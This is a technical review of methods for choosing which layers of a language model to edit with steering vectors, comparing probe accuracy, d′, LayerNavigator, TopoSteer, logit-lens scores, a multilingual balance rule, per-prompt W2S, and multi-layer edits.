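### The probe's weights may be a poor steering vector

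The weights that best detect a concept often differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations, so a trained probe's weights may make a poor steering vector.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is the concept (+1 if present, −1 if absent) plus large random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The difference-in-means is (2, 0), because only the first number changes with the concept. This direction classifies examples poorly because the noise is much larger than the concept's effect. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise and gives a perfect classifier, with weights (1, −1). Scaled to length 1 for steering, these weights become (0.71, −0.71). Adding this vector moves the first number by only 0.71 and also changes the second, which doesn't depend on the concept.

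Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference-in-means, Σ describes how the activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for that variation, as the weights (1, −1) do in the example. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches Δμ. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

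For truthfulness, the direction that classified best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference-in-means direction (Δμ). For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. In Gemma-3-12B, Δμ steered the model on truthfulness even though its AUROC was just 0.60, not much better than guessing. Sadeghi and Becker note that earlier work, including the original study of inference-time intervention, had also found that difference-in-means can steer better than probe weights.

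This problem affects the choice of vector more than the choice of layer. A researcher can rank the layers with probes and then steer with a difference-in-means vector. But a probe's high AUROC may come from a direction the researcher won't use, which is another reason AUROC is a loose guide to the steering effect.

### A formula with two factors

Wang and colleagues tried to improve on probe accuracy by combining it with the number of layers left after the edit:

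$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

L is the edited layer, L_max is the number of the last layer, and probe(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L. The predicted effect is zero unless probe(L) exceeds the threshold θ and more than τ layers remain after L.

Wang and colleagues used a θ of 0.54 and a τ of 0 for Qwen, whose last layer is 27. The table applies these values to three layers with invented accuracies.

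| Layer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy above θ | Layers remaining | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |

Layer 25 has the most accurate probe, but the formula predicts the largest effect at layer 20 because more layers follow it. This prediction is sensitive to θ. With a θ of 0.50, the three predicted effects become 0.55, 0.42 and 0.14, and layer 16 has the largest.

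The formula predicted the best steering layer exactly in Qwen and missed it by one layer in Phi-4. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model to match the steering results, and two adjustable numbers can often be made to fit a single layer. For Phi-4 they needed a τ of 14, which gives every layer from 17 onwards a score of zero, however accurate its probe is. Fitting the formula also requires a steering sweep, which the formula would ideally make unnecessary.

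In MiniCPM, the formula predicted that steering would peak at layer 10, but the measured peak was at layer 19. Other values of θ and τ could not have brought the prediction closer, because the probe was most accurate at layer 10, and every later layer has both a less accurate probe and fewer layers remaining. The formula can therefore only predict a steering peak at or before the probe's peak. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor, specific to each model, stops steering from working in layers that are too early. A simpler possibility is that the measured peak is wrong, since the steering results in MiniCPM were weak.

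The sentiment results for Llama-3.1-8B are a more serious problem for the formula. Between layers 14 and 28, AUROC fell slightly and the number of remaining layers fell from 17 to 3. With AUROC as the probe score, the formula predicts a weaker effect at layer 28 for any θ and τ that allow an effect at layer 14, but the measured effect rose from 0.849 to 1.135. The number of layers left after the edit evidently matters more for some concepts, or for some ways of measuring them, than for others.

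### When a probe can narrow the search

Probes are most useful for excluding early layers. Sadeghi and Becker found that AUROC and the steering effect were both low at the earliest depth in all three models, for truthfulness and for sentiment. A researcher could drop every layer whose probe score is clearly below the maximum, then steer at a few of the rest.

Keeping only the layers within 0.02 of the highest AUROC would have left between five and eight of the ten depths, depending on the model and concept. The best steering layer was among them in all six cases, including truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was layer 10, slightly before the range where most sweeps found their best layers. But the 0.02 cutoff was chosen here after the results were known, so it needs testing on other models before anyone relies on it.

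Editing the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC would have produced 77% of the best available steering effect on average, with a range of 68% to 94%. Always editing the layer halfway through the model would have produced 75% on average and required no probes. However, its results varied more, from 43% to 100%, so using probes may at least have helped avoid the worst layers.

Probe accuracy can't replace steering tests in the second half of the model, where it stays high whether or not edits work. It is also a poor guide when the labelled examples differ in topic, wording or length as well as in the target behaviour, because the probe may be detecting one of those other differences. Testing the probe on topics and prompt formats that weren't in its training data helps to reveal this problem. If the probe does no better than chance at any layer on such a test, the examples probably don't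 capture the behaviour, and the researcher should improve them before running a layer sweep.

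## What else can select a layer without a full search?

Researchers have proposed several scores for choosing a layer without steering at every one. Most need only activations from ordinary runs of the model. They measure how clearly examples with and without a behaviour separate, how much the examples vary, or whether applying the unembedding to a layer's activations already gives the right answer. These scores often identify a good layer, but no study has compared them all on the same tasks. In the one direct comparison of several scores, ranking layers by separation alone did no better on average than picking them at random.

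### How far apart the two groups lie

The discriminability index, d′ (d-prime), measures how well a steering vector separates examples with a behaviour from those without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used it to predict which datasets would produce a useful vector at one fixed layer. Hundia and colleagues calculate d′ at every layer and steer at the layer where it is highest. Calculating d′ requires only the activations used to compute the difference-in-means vector.

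The first step is to find each example's position along the vector. With μ as the midpoint between the two group means, the position of an activation a is

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

This scale puts the mean of the examples with the behaviour at +1 and the mean of the others at −1. The distance between the means is therefore always 2, and d′ divides it by the pooled spread s, the square root of the average of the two groups' variances:

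$$d' = \frac{2}{s}$$

A layer with a spread of 0.65 has a d′ of about 3.1, and a layer with a spread of 1.0 has a d′ of 2.0. If the positions in each group follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the means would sort about 94% of the examples correctly at the layer with the smaller spread and 84% at the other. Multiplying every activation at a layer by the same number doesn't change d′, so the growth of the residual stream doesn't by itself give late layers a higher d′.

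Hundia and colleagues checked the index against their full sweep. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs for each behaviour and model instead of 110. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered a median of 83% of the accuracy gain from steering at the best layer. Trying the three highest-ranked layers and keeping the one that worked best on separate validation questions took 15 runs and raised the median to 97%.

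Results varied widely around the median. Across the 15 combinations of behaviour and model, the top layer recovered the whole gain in five and less than 80% of it in seven. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 27%. For flattery in the same model, steering at the top layer lowered the score from 86% to 82%, while the best layer would have raised it to 88%.

A high d′ doesn't guarantee a good choice, either. Hallucination's separation was among the clearest, with a maximum d′ of roughly 5 to 10, yet its chosen layer fell furthest short of the best one in all three models. Survival instinct had a maximum d′ of only about 1.7 to 2.5, but its chosen layer matched the best one in two of the models.

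For written answers, the index depended heavily on which tokens supplied the activations. Hundia and colleagues had each model write responses under instructions to show a behaviour or its opposite, and computed the vector in three ways:

| Activations used for the vector | Gain recovered by the top layer | Gain recovered by the best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all response tokens | 89% | 100% |
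| Last prompt token, before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last response token | 33% | 90% |

These figures are also medians. A language model scored the behaviour and fluency of the answers, and the researchers rejected any combination of layer and strength that made more than a few of 32 responses unreadable. The index does not measure fluency, so anyone who uses it still needs such a check.

The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, leaving out the first ten layers and, in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, the last ten. The 83% therefore describes a choice among layers that were mostly promising already, and the study doesn't report how well a random layer or the middle layer from the same range would have done. In Sadeghi and Becker's data from the previous section, always using the middle layer produced 75% of the best effect on average. Those were different tasks, but the figure suggests that 83%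 may not be much better than a simple rule would achieve.

### Whether the examples agree on a direction

The index d′ treats the examples as two groups and ignores how they are paired. In *LayerNavigator*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) add a second measure, consistency, that uses the pairs. They designed the score mainly for choosing several layers at once. It reuses the activations used to compute the steering vector, so the extra computation is negligible, and they report better alignment than with earlier selection strategies.

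Nguyen and colleagues give the score for a layer as the sum of two terms, S = D + C. The first is discriminability,

$$D = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

where B is the variance between the group means along the steering vector and W is the variance within the groups. The second is consistency,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_i, v)$$

where δ is the difference between the two activations in a pair. C is 1 if every pair differs in exactly the same direction, and it falls as the directions spread out.

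D is another way of writing d′. If the two groups are equally large and both measures use the same activations, then

$$D = \frac{d'^{2}}{d'^{2}+4}$$

The layers with a d′ of 3.1 and 2.0 have a D of 0.70 and 0.50, respectively. D always rises when d′ rises, so the two measures rank layers in the same order, and tests of D alone are also evidence about d′. The measures differ only in scale, which matters here because D has to be added to C.

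### When variation counts in a layer's favour

Nguyen and colleagues' method, TopoSteer, scores each layer using the differences between paired activations, rather than the distance between the two groups. It first rescales each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few coordinates with large values don't dominate the distances. It then treats each difference as a point and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of straight lines with the smallest total length that connects all the points. The layer with the longest tree gets the highest score. The calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of pairs but needs no further runs of the model.

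The three invented pairs from the first section show how this can reverse the ranking. Their differences are (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 2), and their mean, the steering vector, is (2, 1). Now imagine a second layer with the same group means, where every activation lies twice as far from its group's mean. The steering vector stays the same, but the differences become (2, 1), (4, −1) and (0, 3). Leaving out the rescaling step, the scores are:

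| Score | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Discriminability, D | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Consistency, C | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Spanning-tree length | 2.8 | 5.7 |

The larger variation makes the two groups overlap more, which lowers d′ and D. It also moves the differences further apart, which lengthens the tree. LayerNavigator would choose the first layer and TopoSteer the second. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for the general case. If σ multiplies the variation within groups while the group means and the rescaling stay fixed, the tree length grows in proportion to σ, while discriminability becomes

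$$D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B+\sigma^{2}W}$$

and falls. Real layers also differ in their group means and in other ways, so the two methods sometimes agree.

The proof shows that the rankings can be opposite, but not which one is better for steering. TopoSteer's preference for more variation is hard to justify from the arithmetic of the edit, because the mean describes the individual differences less well when they vary more. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the amount of variation matters and that LayerNavigator misses it, but they don't use this to explain why more variation should make steering work better, so the case for TopoSteer depends on its test results.

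TopoSteer was tested on six character traits and similar dispositions, using about 700 pairs to compute the vectors and scores and 100 new questions for evaluation. The models answered yes or no, and the result was the average probability of the answer that matched the trait. Across five models and layer budgets of one, two and three, the paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four.

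According to the paper's results table, that record belongs to a variant of the method that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree, so it measures only how widely the directions spread. The standard version, which the theory describes, won seven comparisons, tied one and lost seven. This fits poorly with the paper's criticism that LayerNavigator's consistency term ignores the length of the differences, because the more successful variant ignores length too. That variant also tends to favour layers where consistency is low.

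With one edited layer, the average probabilities of the matching answer, in percent, were:

| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
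| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Discriminability alone beat a random layer in only two of the five models. LayerNavigator did better than either, which suggests its consistency term is useful. The unit-length variant has the highest average, but its lead over LayerNavigator comes almost entirely from Qwen-3B. Without that model, the two averages are 81.1 and 81.0. In the two largest models, the choice of method hardly mattered, because steering at any of the chosen layers had little effect.

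In a test of conscientiousness on Qwen-3B with three edited layers, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 52%, while the unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the 36-layer model, and reached 85%. The gain may come from correcting the model's preference for "Yes" or "No", as in Wang and Koehn's letter-choice experiment, and may not carry over to written text.

The yes-or-no format also affects the scores. "Yes" is the answer that shows the trait in half the pairs, and "No" is in the other half. Each difference therefore includes the difference between the two words, with opposite signs in the two halves. These word differences cancel in the steering vector, but they split the pairs' differences into two clusters. A tree then needs one long line to join the clusters, whose length is unrelated to the trait. TopoSteer reports the share of the tree's length that comes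 from its longest line, so researchers can spot layers whose score depends on such a gap.

### Where the unembedding can read the answer

A very different score, the Linear Accessibility Profile, uses the logit lens. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, collects prompts with one correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of", and measures how often the lens ranks that token first at each layer:

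$$A(l) = \frac{\text{prompts whose correct token ranks first at layer } l}{\text{all prompts}}$$

If the lens ranks the right token first for 51 of 100 prompts at layer 24, that layer's score is 0.51. The recommended layer is the one with the highest score. The method needs no training and adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the model once on each prompt. Billa estimates that steering at every layer of a 32-layer model would take about 30 times as much compute.

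The main tests covered arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations such as opposites, and analogies. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Billa added a difference-in-means vector for one target answer and measured the change in that answer's probability. Across layers, the rank correlation between the score and the steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the task, and from 0.66 to 0.93 in three larger models.

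The two quantities agree partly because both rise towards the end of the model. Their correlation over all five tasks drops from 0.78 to 0.51 after correcting for the layer's position, and for geography alone the corrected correlation is no longer statistically significant. With the last layer excluded, the highest-scoring layer gave at least 99.6% of the best available effect in every task. A fixed rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer would also have done well, giving between 79% and 100%. With the last layer included, it had the highest score for geography, but steering there had almost no effect.

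The score can also help decide whether a concept is worth steering. Billa built 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and compared each pair's highest score with its largest steering effect. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Many pairs had a score and an effect near zero, which tends to raise the correlation. Among pairs with a score above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in the Pythia and Gemma models and stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the Llama model and two Qwen models.

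The usual advice to steer in the middle layers failed in one demonstration. Billa computed a vector from 20 prompts whose answer was "Paris" and 20 whose answer was "London", then added it to the London prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering at layer 13 left the sample completions unchanged. At layer 22, where the score was highest, the model placed Big Ben "in the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering at layer 8 had no effect, but at layer 13 the model named Paris as the capital of England. The reported examples all use a strength of 1, so a stronger edit in the middle might have worked.

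These results fit the arithmetic of late edits, since the logit lens measures whether activations at a layer already match the unembedding. The tuned lens, which corrects for differences between layers, is better at showing when a prediction first forms. But it was worse for choosing where to steer, and layers selected with it gave only 8% of the best effect for analogies and 47% for sequences. The model applies the ordinary unembedding to a steered activation without that correction, so the logit lens is closer to what happens to the edit.

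This also limits the method. In all five tasks, the score was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, so the method could only recommend layers in roughly the last third of the model. It would miss a middle layer where an edit works by changing what later layers compute. It also favours the layers where a constant vector is most likely to promote the same word whether or not it fits the context. That does little harm when the task is to change a single next token.

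A good score does not guarantee that steering will work. On questions about odd and even numbers, the score reached 0.27, but steering had almost no effect because the difference between the two groups pointed more strongly towards thousands of other tokens than towards "odd". Billa also lists the choice between "he" and "she" as a failure, on the grounds that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. The evidence for this case is unclear because the text gives the steering effect as 0.012, but an appendix table gives 0.151.

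The method's most serious restriction is that it needs a single known target token. Hundia and colleagues point out that no single token stands for flattery, hallucination or corrigibility. To apply the profile to refusal, Billa had to replace the score with a measure of how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, which brings the method back to class separation. The paper suggests using the first token of a longer answer or a set of acceptable tokens, but leaves systematic tests for later.

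### A balance point for choosing a language

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) offers a rule specifically for making a model write in a chosen language. The rule is to look for a layer where information shared between languages and information specific to each language are equally strong. It is based on the idea that the model needs the shared information to keep the meaning of the text and the language-specific information to write in the right language.

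The input is text in N languages. At each layer, the method computes a vector for every language, equal to its mean activation minus the mean for the other languages, and then the correlation between every two vectors. The eigenvalues of the resulting table, written λ, measure how much of the pattern lies along each of N independent axes. The shared part is the fraction that belongs to the largest:

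$$f = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

The shared part, f, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the language-specific part, s, is 1 − f. The rule selects layers where the curves for f and s cross, at 0.5. With three languages the eigenvalues add up to 3, so if the largest is 2.4, f is 0.8 and shared structure dominates. The two parts are equal when the largest eigenvalue is 1.5.

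The curves crossed near layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and between layers 13 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then asked the models for translations in one of 20 languages while using sparse autoencoders to steer them towards another. They repeated the test on summaries of 108 documents. Steering at layers near the crossings gave the best overall balance between writing in the intended language and preserving the meaning. Because the curves can be computed from ordinary activations, researchers can also use the rule to choose a layer without training an autoencoder for every one, which takes about three hours per layer on a high-end graphics processor.

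The rule failed when the prompt was already in the target language. With these prompts, quality kept improving towards the later layers in Llama, while earlier layers worked better in Gemma. One publicly available set of autoencoders for Llama had no crossing, and steering with it achieved almost nothing at any layer, so the lack of a crossing may be a sign that steering with a set of autoencoders will work poorly.

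The 0.5 cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. The paper calls it a working definition of balance and doesn't claim that it is the best choice. The lowest possible f is 1/N, so where f crosses 0.5 may depend on how many languages the researcher includes. And f measures only how strongly the vectors line up along one axis, so it would be the same if half of them pointed in the opposite direction, which most people wouldn't call shared structure.

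### A different layer for each prompt

These methods all choose one layer, or a small set of layers, for a whole task. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, argue that the best layer also depends on the prompt. A vector for positive sentiment may need to change ideas about acting in a film review and about flavour in a restaurant review, and the model may form those ideas at different layers. Their method, W2S, predicts a layer for each prompt.

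Gadgil and colleagues used a full sweep to create the training labels. For every training prompt, they steered at each layer with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they subtracted the log-probability of the unwanted answer from that of the wanted one, and then they fitted a straight line to these differences for each layer. The slope, which they call steerability, measures how strongly and steadily the model responds. They labelled each prompt with the layer that had the steepest upward slope, then trained a small neural network to predict that label from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that summarises its meaning.

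They tested W2S on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about character and risky behaviour. If every prompt had its own best layer, steerability would exceed that of the best fixed layer by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The predictions captured only part of this:

| Model | Steerability, best fixed layer | Steerability, W2S | Increase | Share of prompts that respond |
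|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 75% → 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 83% → 85% |

These figures are for difference-in-means vectors. With vectors that also varied by prompt, the increases were 13% and 10%. Gadgil and colleagues describe their predictor's accuracy as moderate, and suggest that it still helps because the second- or third-best layer for a prompt is often better than the fixed one. The advantage held when they added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the test prompts, with increases of 12% to 47% for difference-in-means vectors.

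For open-ended tasks, the paper compared the log-probabilities of complete good and bad answers. W2S raised steerability for safety from slightly below zero to 0.86 in Llama and from 5.0 to 6.0 in Qwen. For truthfulness, the paper reports the same averages for both models, 0.715 with a fixed layer and 0.830 with W2S. Two such different models are very unlikely to match exactly, so at least one pair of numbers is probably a copying error. GPT-5.5 rated the fluency, repetition and coherence of the steered text, and every average was above 4.5 out of 5, about the same as without steering.

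W2S improves on a fixed layer, but it still needs a full sweep during training. That sweep takes as much work as one to find a fixed layer, and a researcher has to repeat it for a new model. After training, choosing a layer for each new prompt adds less than a second.

### What the methods assume

| Method | What it needs | Where it expects steering to work | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | Contrastive pairs | Where the two groups separate most | Five behaviours, multiple choice and written answers |
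| LayerNavigator | Contrastive pairs | Where the groups separate and the pairs differ in a similar direction | Six traits and dispositions, yes or no |
| TopoSteer | Contrastive pairs | Where the differences between pairs vary most | The same six |
| Linear Accessibility Profile | Prompts with one correct next token | Where the unembedding can read the answer | Facts, arithmetic and word tasks |
| Multilingual rule | Text in many languages | Where shared and language-specific information balance | Translation and summaries |
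| W2S | A full sweep on training prompts | At the layers that worked for similar prompts | 13 behaviours, truthfulness and safety |

Some of these assumptions contradict each other. LayerNavigator favors pairs that agree and TopoSteer favors pairs that differ, yet both beat random selection on average in the same test. The Linear Accessibility Profile gives zero to middle layers where other studies successfully steered refusal and flattery. These conflicts may mean that different layers suit different kinds of target, or that some scores work for reasons other than those their designers give.

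The strong results for d′ are also hard to reconcile with the poor results for discriminability alone, since the two rank layers in the same way. One likely reason is that Hundia and colleagues tried five steering strengths at each chosen layer and kept the best, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used a strength of 1 everywhere, which can make a good layer look bad. The two studies also used different questions, models and candidate layers. Dang and Ngo's Selective Steering method also selects layers by class separation, but it combines this with a different kind of edit, so their results don't resolve the disagreement.

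Only Nguyen and colleagues compared several of the scores on the same test. Their comparison left out the simplest alternative, always steering at the middle layer, but included Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, which tests candidate layers by steering. Averaged over budgets of one to three layers, that method reached a probability of 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for the standard version of TopoSteer, and took 15.9 minutes per model instead of 8.4. Avoiding steering tests on yes-or-no questions therefore saved a few minutes but gave slightly worse results. It would save much more time on written answers.

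## Do interventions at several layers outperform one?

Editing several layers often changes behaviour more than editing one, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from using more layers and how much from the larger total edit. With the same method, steering at every layer instead of one raised the average score by 16.5 percentage points in one model but lowered it by 7.1 in another. The case for editing several layers is strongest when the goal is to remove a topic, because after a single edit, later layers can write the topic back into the residual stream.

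### Extra layers usually make the edit stronger

A vector added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If an operator steers at a set of layers S, the last activation therefore contains the sum

$$\alpha\sum_{l\in S} v^{l}$$

plus whatever the edits changed in the outputs of later blocks. Two vectors of length 2 add up to a length of 4 if they point in the same direction, and to 2.8 if they are at right angles.

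Difference-in-means vectors from nearby layers are likely to point in similar directions, because each one measures the whole difference built up so far. Suppose the difference between examples with and without a behaviour has length 1 after layer 10, 2 after layer 11 and 3 after layer 12, always in the same direction. Adding all three vectors at strength 1 shifts the residual stream by 6, twice the largest difference in the examples. Adding only the layer 12 vector shifts it by 3. If the three-layer edit changes the behaviour more, adding the layer 12 vector at strength 2 might have worked just as well.

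A fair comparison therefore has to match the total strength. It also has to give the single edit a good layer and strength, since an operator would normally tune both. Wang and colleagues did not match the total strength in their joy experiment in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, because they gave each of their four layers the full strength of the single-layer edit.

### One, two and three layers in five models

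Nguyen and colleagues also ran their yes-or-no test with two and three steered layers. The table shows the average probability of the matching answer, in percent, for layers chosen by LayerNavigator and for layers chosen at random.

| Model | LayerNavigator, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Random, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 73.8 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 73.4 |
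| Llama-8B | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 83.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Average | 77.7 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

Adding a second layer raised the average by 1.2 to 3.8 points for all five selection methods in the study. Adding a third didn't help further, changing the average by between −1.0 and +0.1 points.

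The averages combine two model families with different results. In both Llama models, steering two layers beat steering one with every selection method. In the three Qwen models, two layers beat one in only 6 of 15 combinations of model and method. With three layers chosen by LayerNavigator, Qwen-32B scored 81.8%, below its unsteered score of 82.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues added each layer's vector at a strength of 1, so the total push grew with the number of layers. We would expect the steady rise in Llama-8B if a strength of 1 at one layer were too weak for that model. Similarly, if steering already hurts a model slightly, as it did at random layers in Qwen-3B, more steering should hurt more. Steering a single layer at a strength of 2 would have helped to test this explanation, but every edit in this comparison had a strength of 1.

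They also tried adding the layers one at a time. After each edit, they ran the contrastive pairs through the steered model, computed new vectors and scores, and used those to choose the next layer. This avoids choosing the second layer from activations recorded before the first edit changed them. But the averages hardly changed. LayerNavigator's choices scored 79.8% with two layers and 79.2% with three, compared with 79.9% and 78.9% when the layers were all added at once.

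One likely reason is that the first edit adds the same vector to both activations in a pair, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The new vectors can differ from the old ones only because later layers respond differently to the two shifted activations. Recomputing the vectors therefore doesn't stop several layers from adding much the same difference.

### Steering at every layer

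Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, used vectors that should overlap less. They first trained LoRA weight changes, called adapters, one for each of three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then calculated how fast each layer's output would change if someone turned the adapter up slightly from zero. The steering vector is the average of that rate over M examples:

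$$v^{l} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left.\frac{\partial h^{l}(x_m, s)}{\partial s}\right|_{s=0}$$

Here s is the strength of the adapter and x is the activation entering the layer. The derivative covers only the change in that layer's own weights, so a vector for layer 20 leaves out the shift that the adapter causes at layer 10. A difference-in-means vector would include it.

Kunda and colleagues tested each style alone and in combination with the others, using 100 prompts per combination. A separate classifier decided whether each answer showed the requested style. The table gives the percentage of answers that did, first with one layer steered and then with all layers steered. The results are for their main method, which includes an extra step to make the adapters combine better.

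| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.2 → 66.0 | 74.2 → 89.8 | 77.8 → 87.8 | 64.7 → 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 → 0.3 | 63.5 → 64.7 | 47.5 → 41.2 | 42.5 → 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.5 → 0.3 | 60.1 → 56.9 | 35.4 → 45.6 | 32.0 → 34.3 |

In Qwen, all three styles improved by more than the measurement uncertainty. Most of the loss in Mistral came from analogies, which almost disappeared. The 95% intervals overlap for the other changes in Mistral and all the changes in Gemma. Without the extra step, the averages moved in the same directions, from 55.4% to 76.4% in Qwen, 40.7% to 32.6% in Mistral and 31.8% to 33.7% in Gemma.

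The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers. Kunda and colleagues didn't match total strength between the two conditions and used differently trained adapters for them, so the vectors differ too. They also chose the single layer by class separation alone, which did no better than random choice in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Some of Qwen's gain could therefore come from replacing a poorly chosen layer with a set that includes better ones.

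"All layers" also meant something different in each model, because some layers had much longer vectors than others. To measure this, Kunda and colleagues calculated an effective layer count,

$$P = \frac{1}{\sum_l p_l^{2}}$$

where p is a layer's share of the total squared length of the vectors. If ten layers have equal shares, P is 10. If one of four layers has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, P is only 1.9.

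The average count was 7.4 in Qwen, 11.1 in Mistral and 20.3 in Gemma. Qwen had the most concentrated edit and gained the most, but this pattern does not hold across all three models, since Gemma had the most evenly spread edit and still did slightly better than with one layer. The count also does not adjust for the growth of the residual stream, so a long vector near the output can make up most of the total without being large relative to the stream at that layer.

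Kunda and colleagues say their method can steer at every layer without degrading the output. But the classifier measured only style, so an answer full of archaic words could count as a success even if it made little sense.

### Twelve layers against one at equal total strength

In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to control for strength. They tried to get a tutoring model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make a particular teaching move in its next reply. The seven moves included giving a hint, asking the student to justify a step and stating the answer.

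Fawzi and colleagues steered the model at every second layer from 6 to 28 and trained the vectors for all 12 layers together over five rounds. In each round, the model wrote replies while steered with the current vectors. A second model labelled the move in each reply and rejected replies that were irrelevant or ungrammatical. The researchers then adjusted the vectors to make replies with the target move more probable than in the unsteered model, and replies with other moves less probable.

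At a strength of 1.5, the model made the target move in 81% to 89% of its replies, depending on the dataset, and 87% to 94% of the replies passed a fluency check. Relevance and fluency fell sharply at strengths above 2.

Fawzi and colleagues compared editing twelve layers with editing only layer 20, which they chose because earlier work had found that steering worked in Qwen models at roughly that depth. They lengthened the layer-20 vector until its norm equalled the combined norm of the twelve edits at a strength of 1.5. Editing twelve layers produced the target move more often for all seven moves (p < .001 for each).

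The p-values make chance an implausible explanation, but the matching may still have been unfair to the single layer. The combined norm could mean the sum of the twelve norms or the square root of the sum of their squares, and the paper's description fits either. The table shows how large the single edit would have to be under each definition if each of the twelve edits had a norm of 3 and the residual stream had a norm of 50 throughout.

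| Edit | Norm | Share of the residual norm |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the twelve edits | 3 | 6% |
| Single edit, matched to the sum of the lengths | 36 | 72% |
| Single edit, matched to the root of the summed squares | 10.4 | 21% |

Adding a vector with 72% of the residual norm, at right angles to the activation, would turn the activation by about 36 degrees in one step. The model may never have processed such an activation in training, and its text could become incoherent before it makes any recognisable teaching move. The twelve small edits would let the model process part of the change before the next part is added.

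The second way of matching could make the single edit too weak instead. If the twelve vectors all point in the same direction, they push the stream by 36 in total, but the single edit pushes it by only 10.4. Steering layer 20 at a range of strengths and comparing its best result with the twelve-layer result would settle this, but Fawzi and colleagues don't report that test. For this comparison, they give only the share of replies with the target move, so we can't tell whether the single-layer replies were fluent but made the wrong move, or were broken.

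Layer 20 may also have been a poor choice. In two further tests, the researchers divided the twelve layers into three groups. In the first test they removed one group at a time from the trained set, and in the second they trained new vectors for each group alone.

| Layers | Effect of removing the group | Result when trained and used alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10, 12 | Worse on six of the seven moves | Competitive with all twelve layers for four moves |
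| 14, 16, 18, 20 | Worse on three moves | Good for feedback and for questions about how the student feels |
| 22, 24, 26, 28 | No move got worse and one improved | Much worse for most moves |

Removing any group of layers weakens the total push, so it would probably cause some loss. But removing the last four layers caused none, which suggests that the loss from removing the early ones wasn't due only to a weaker push. A single edit between layers 6 and 12 might have come closer to matching the full set than the edit at layer 20 did.

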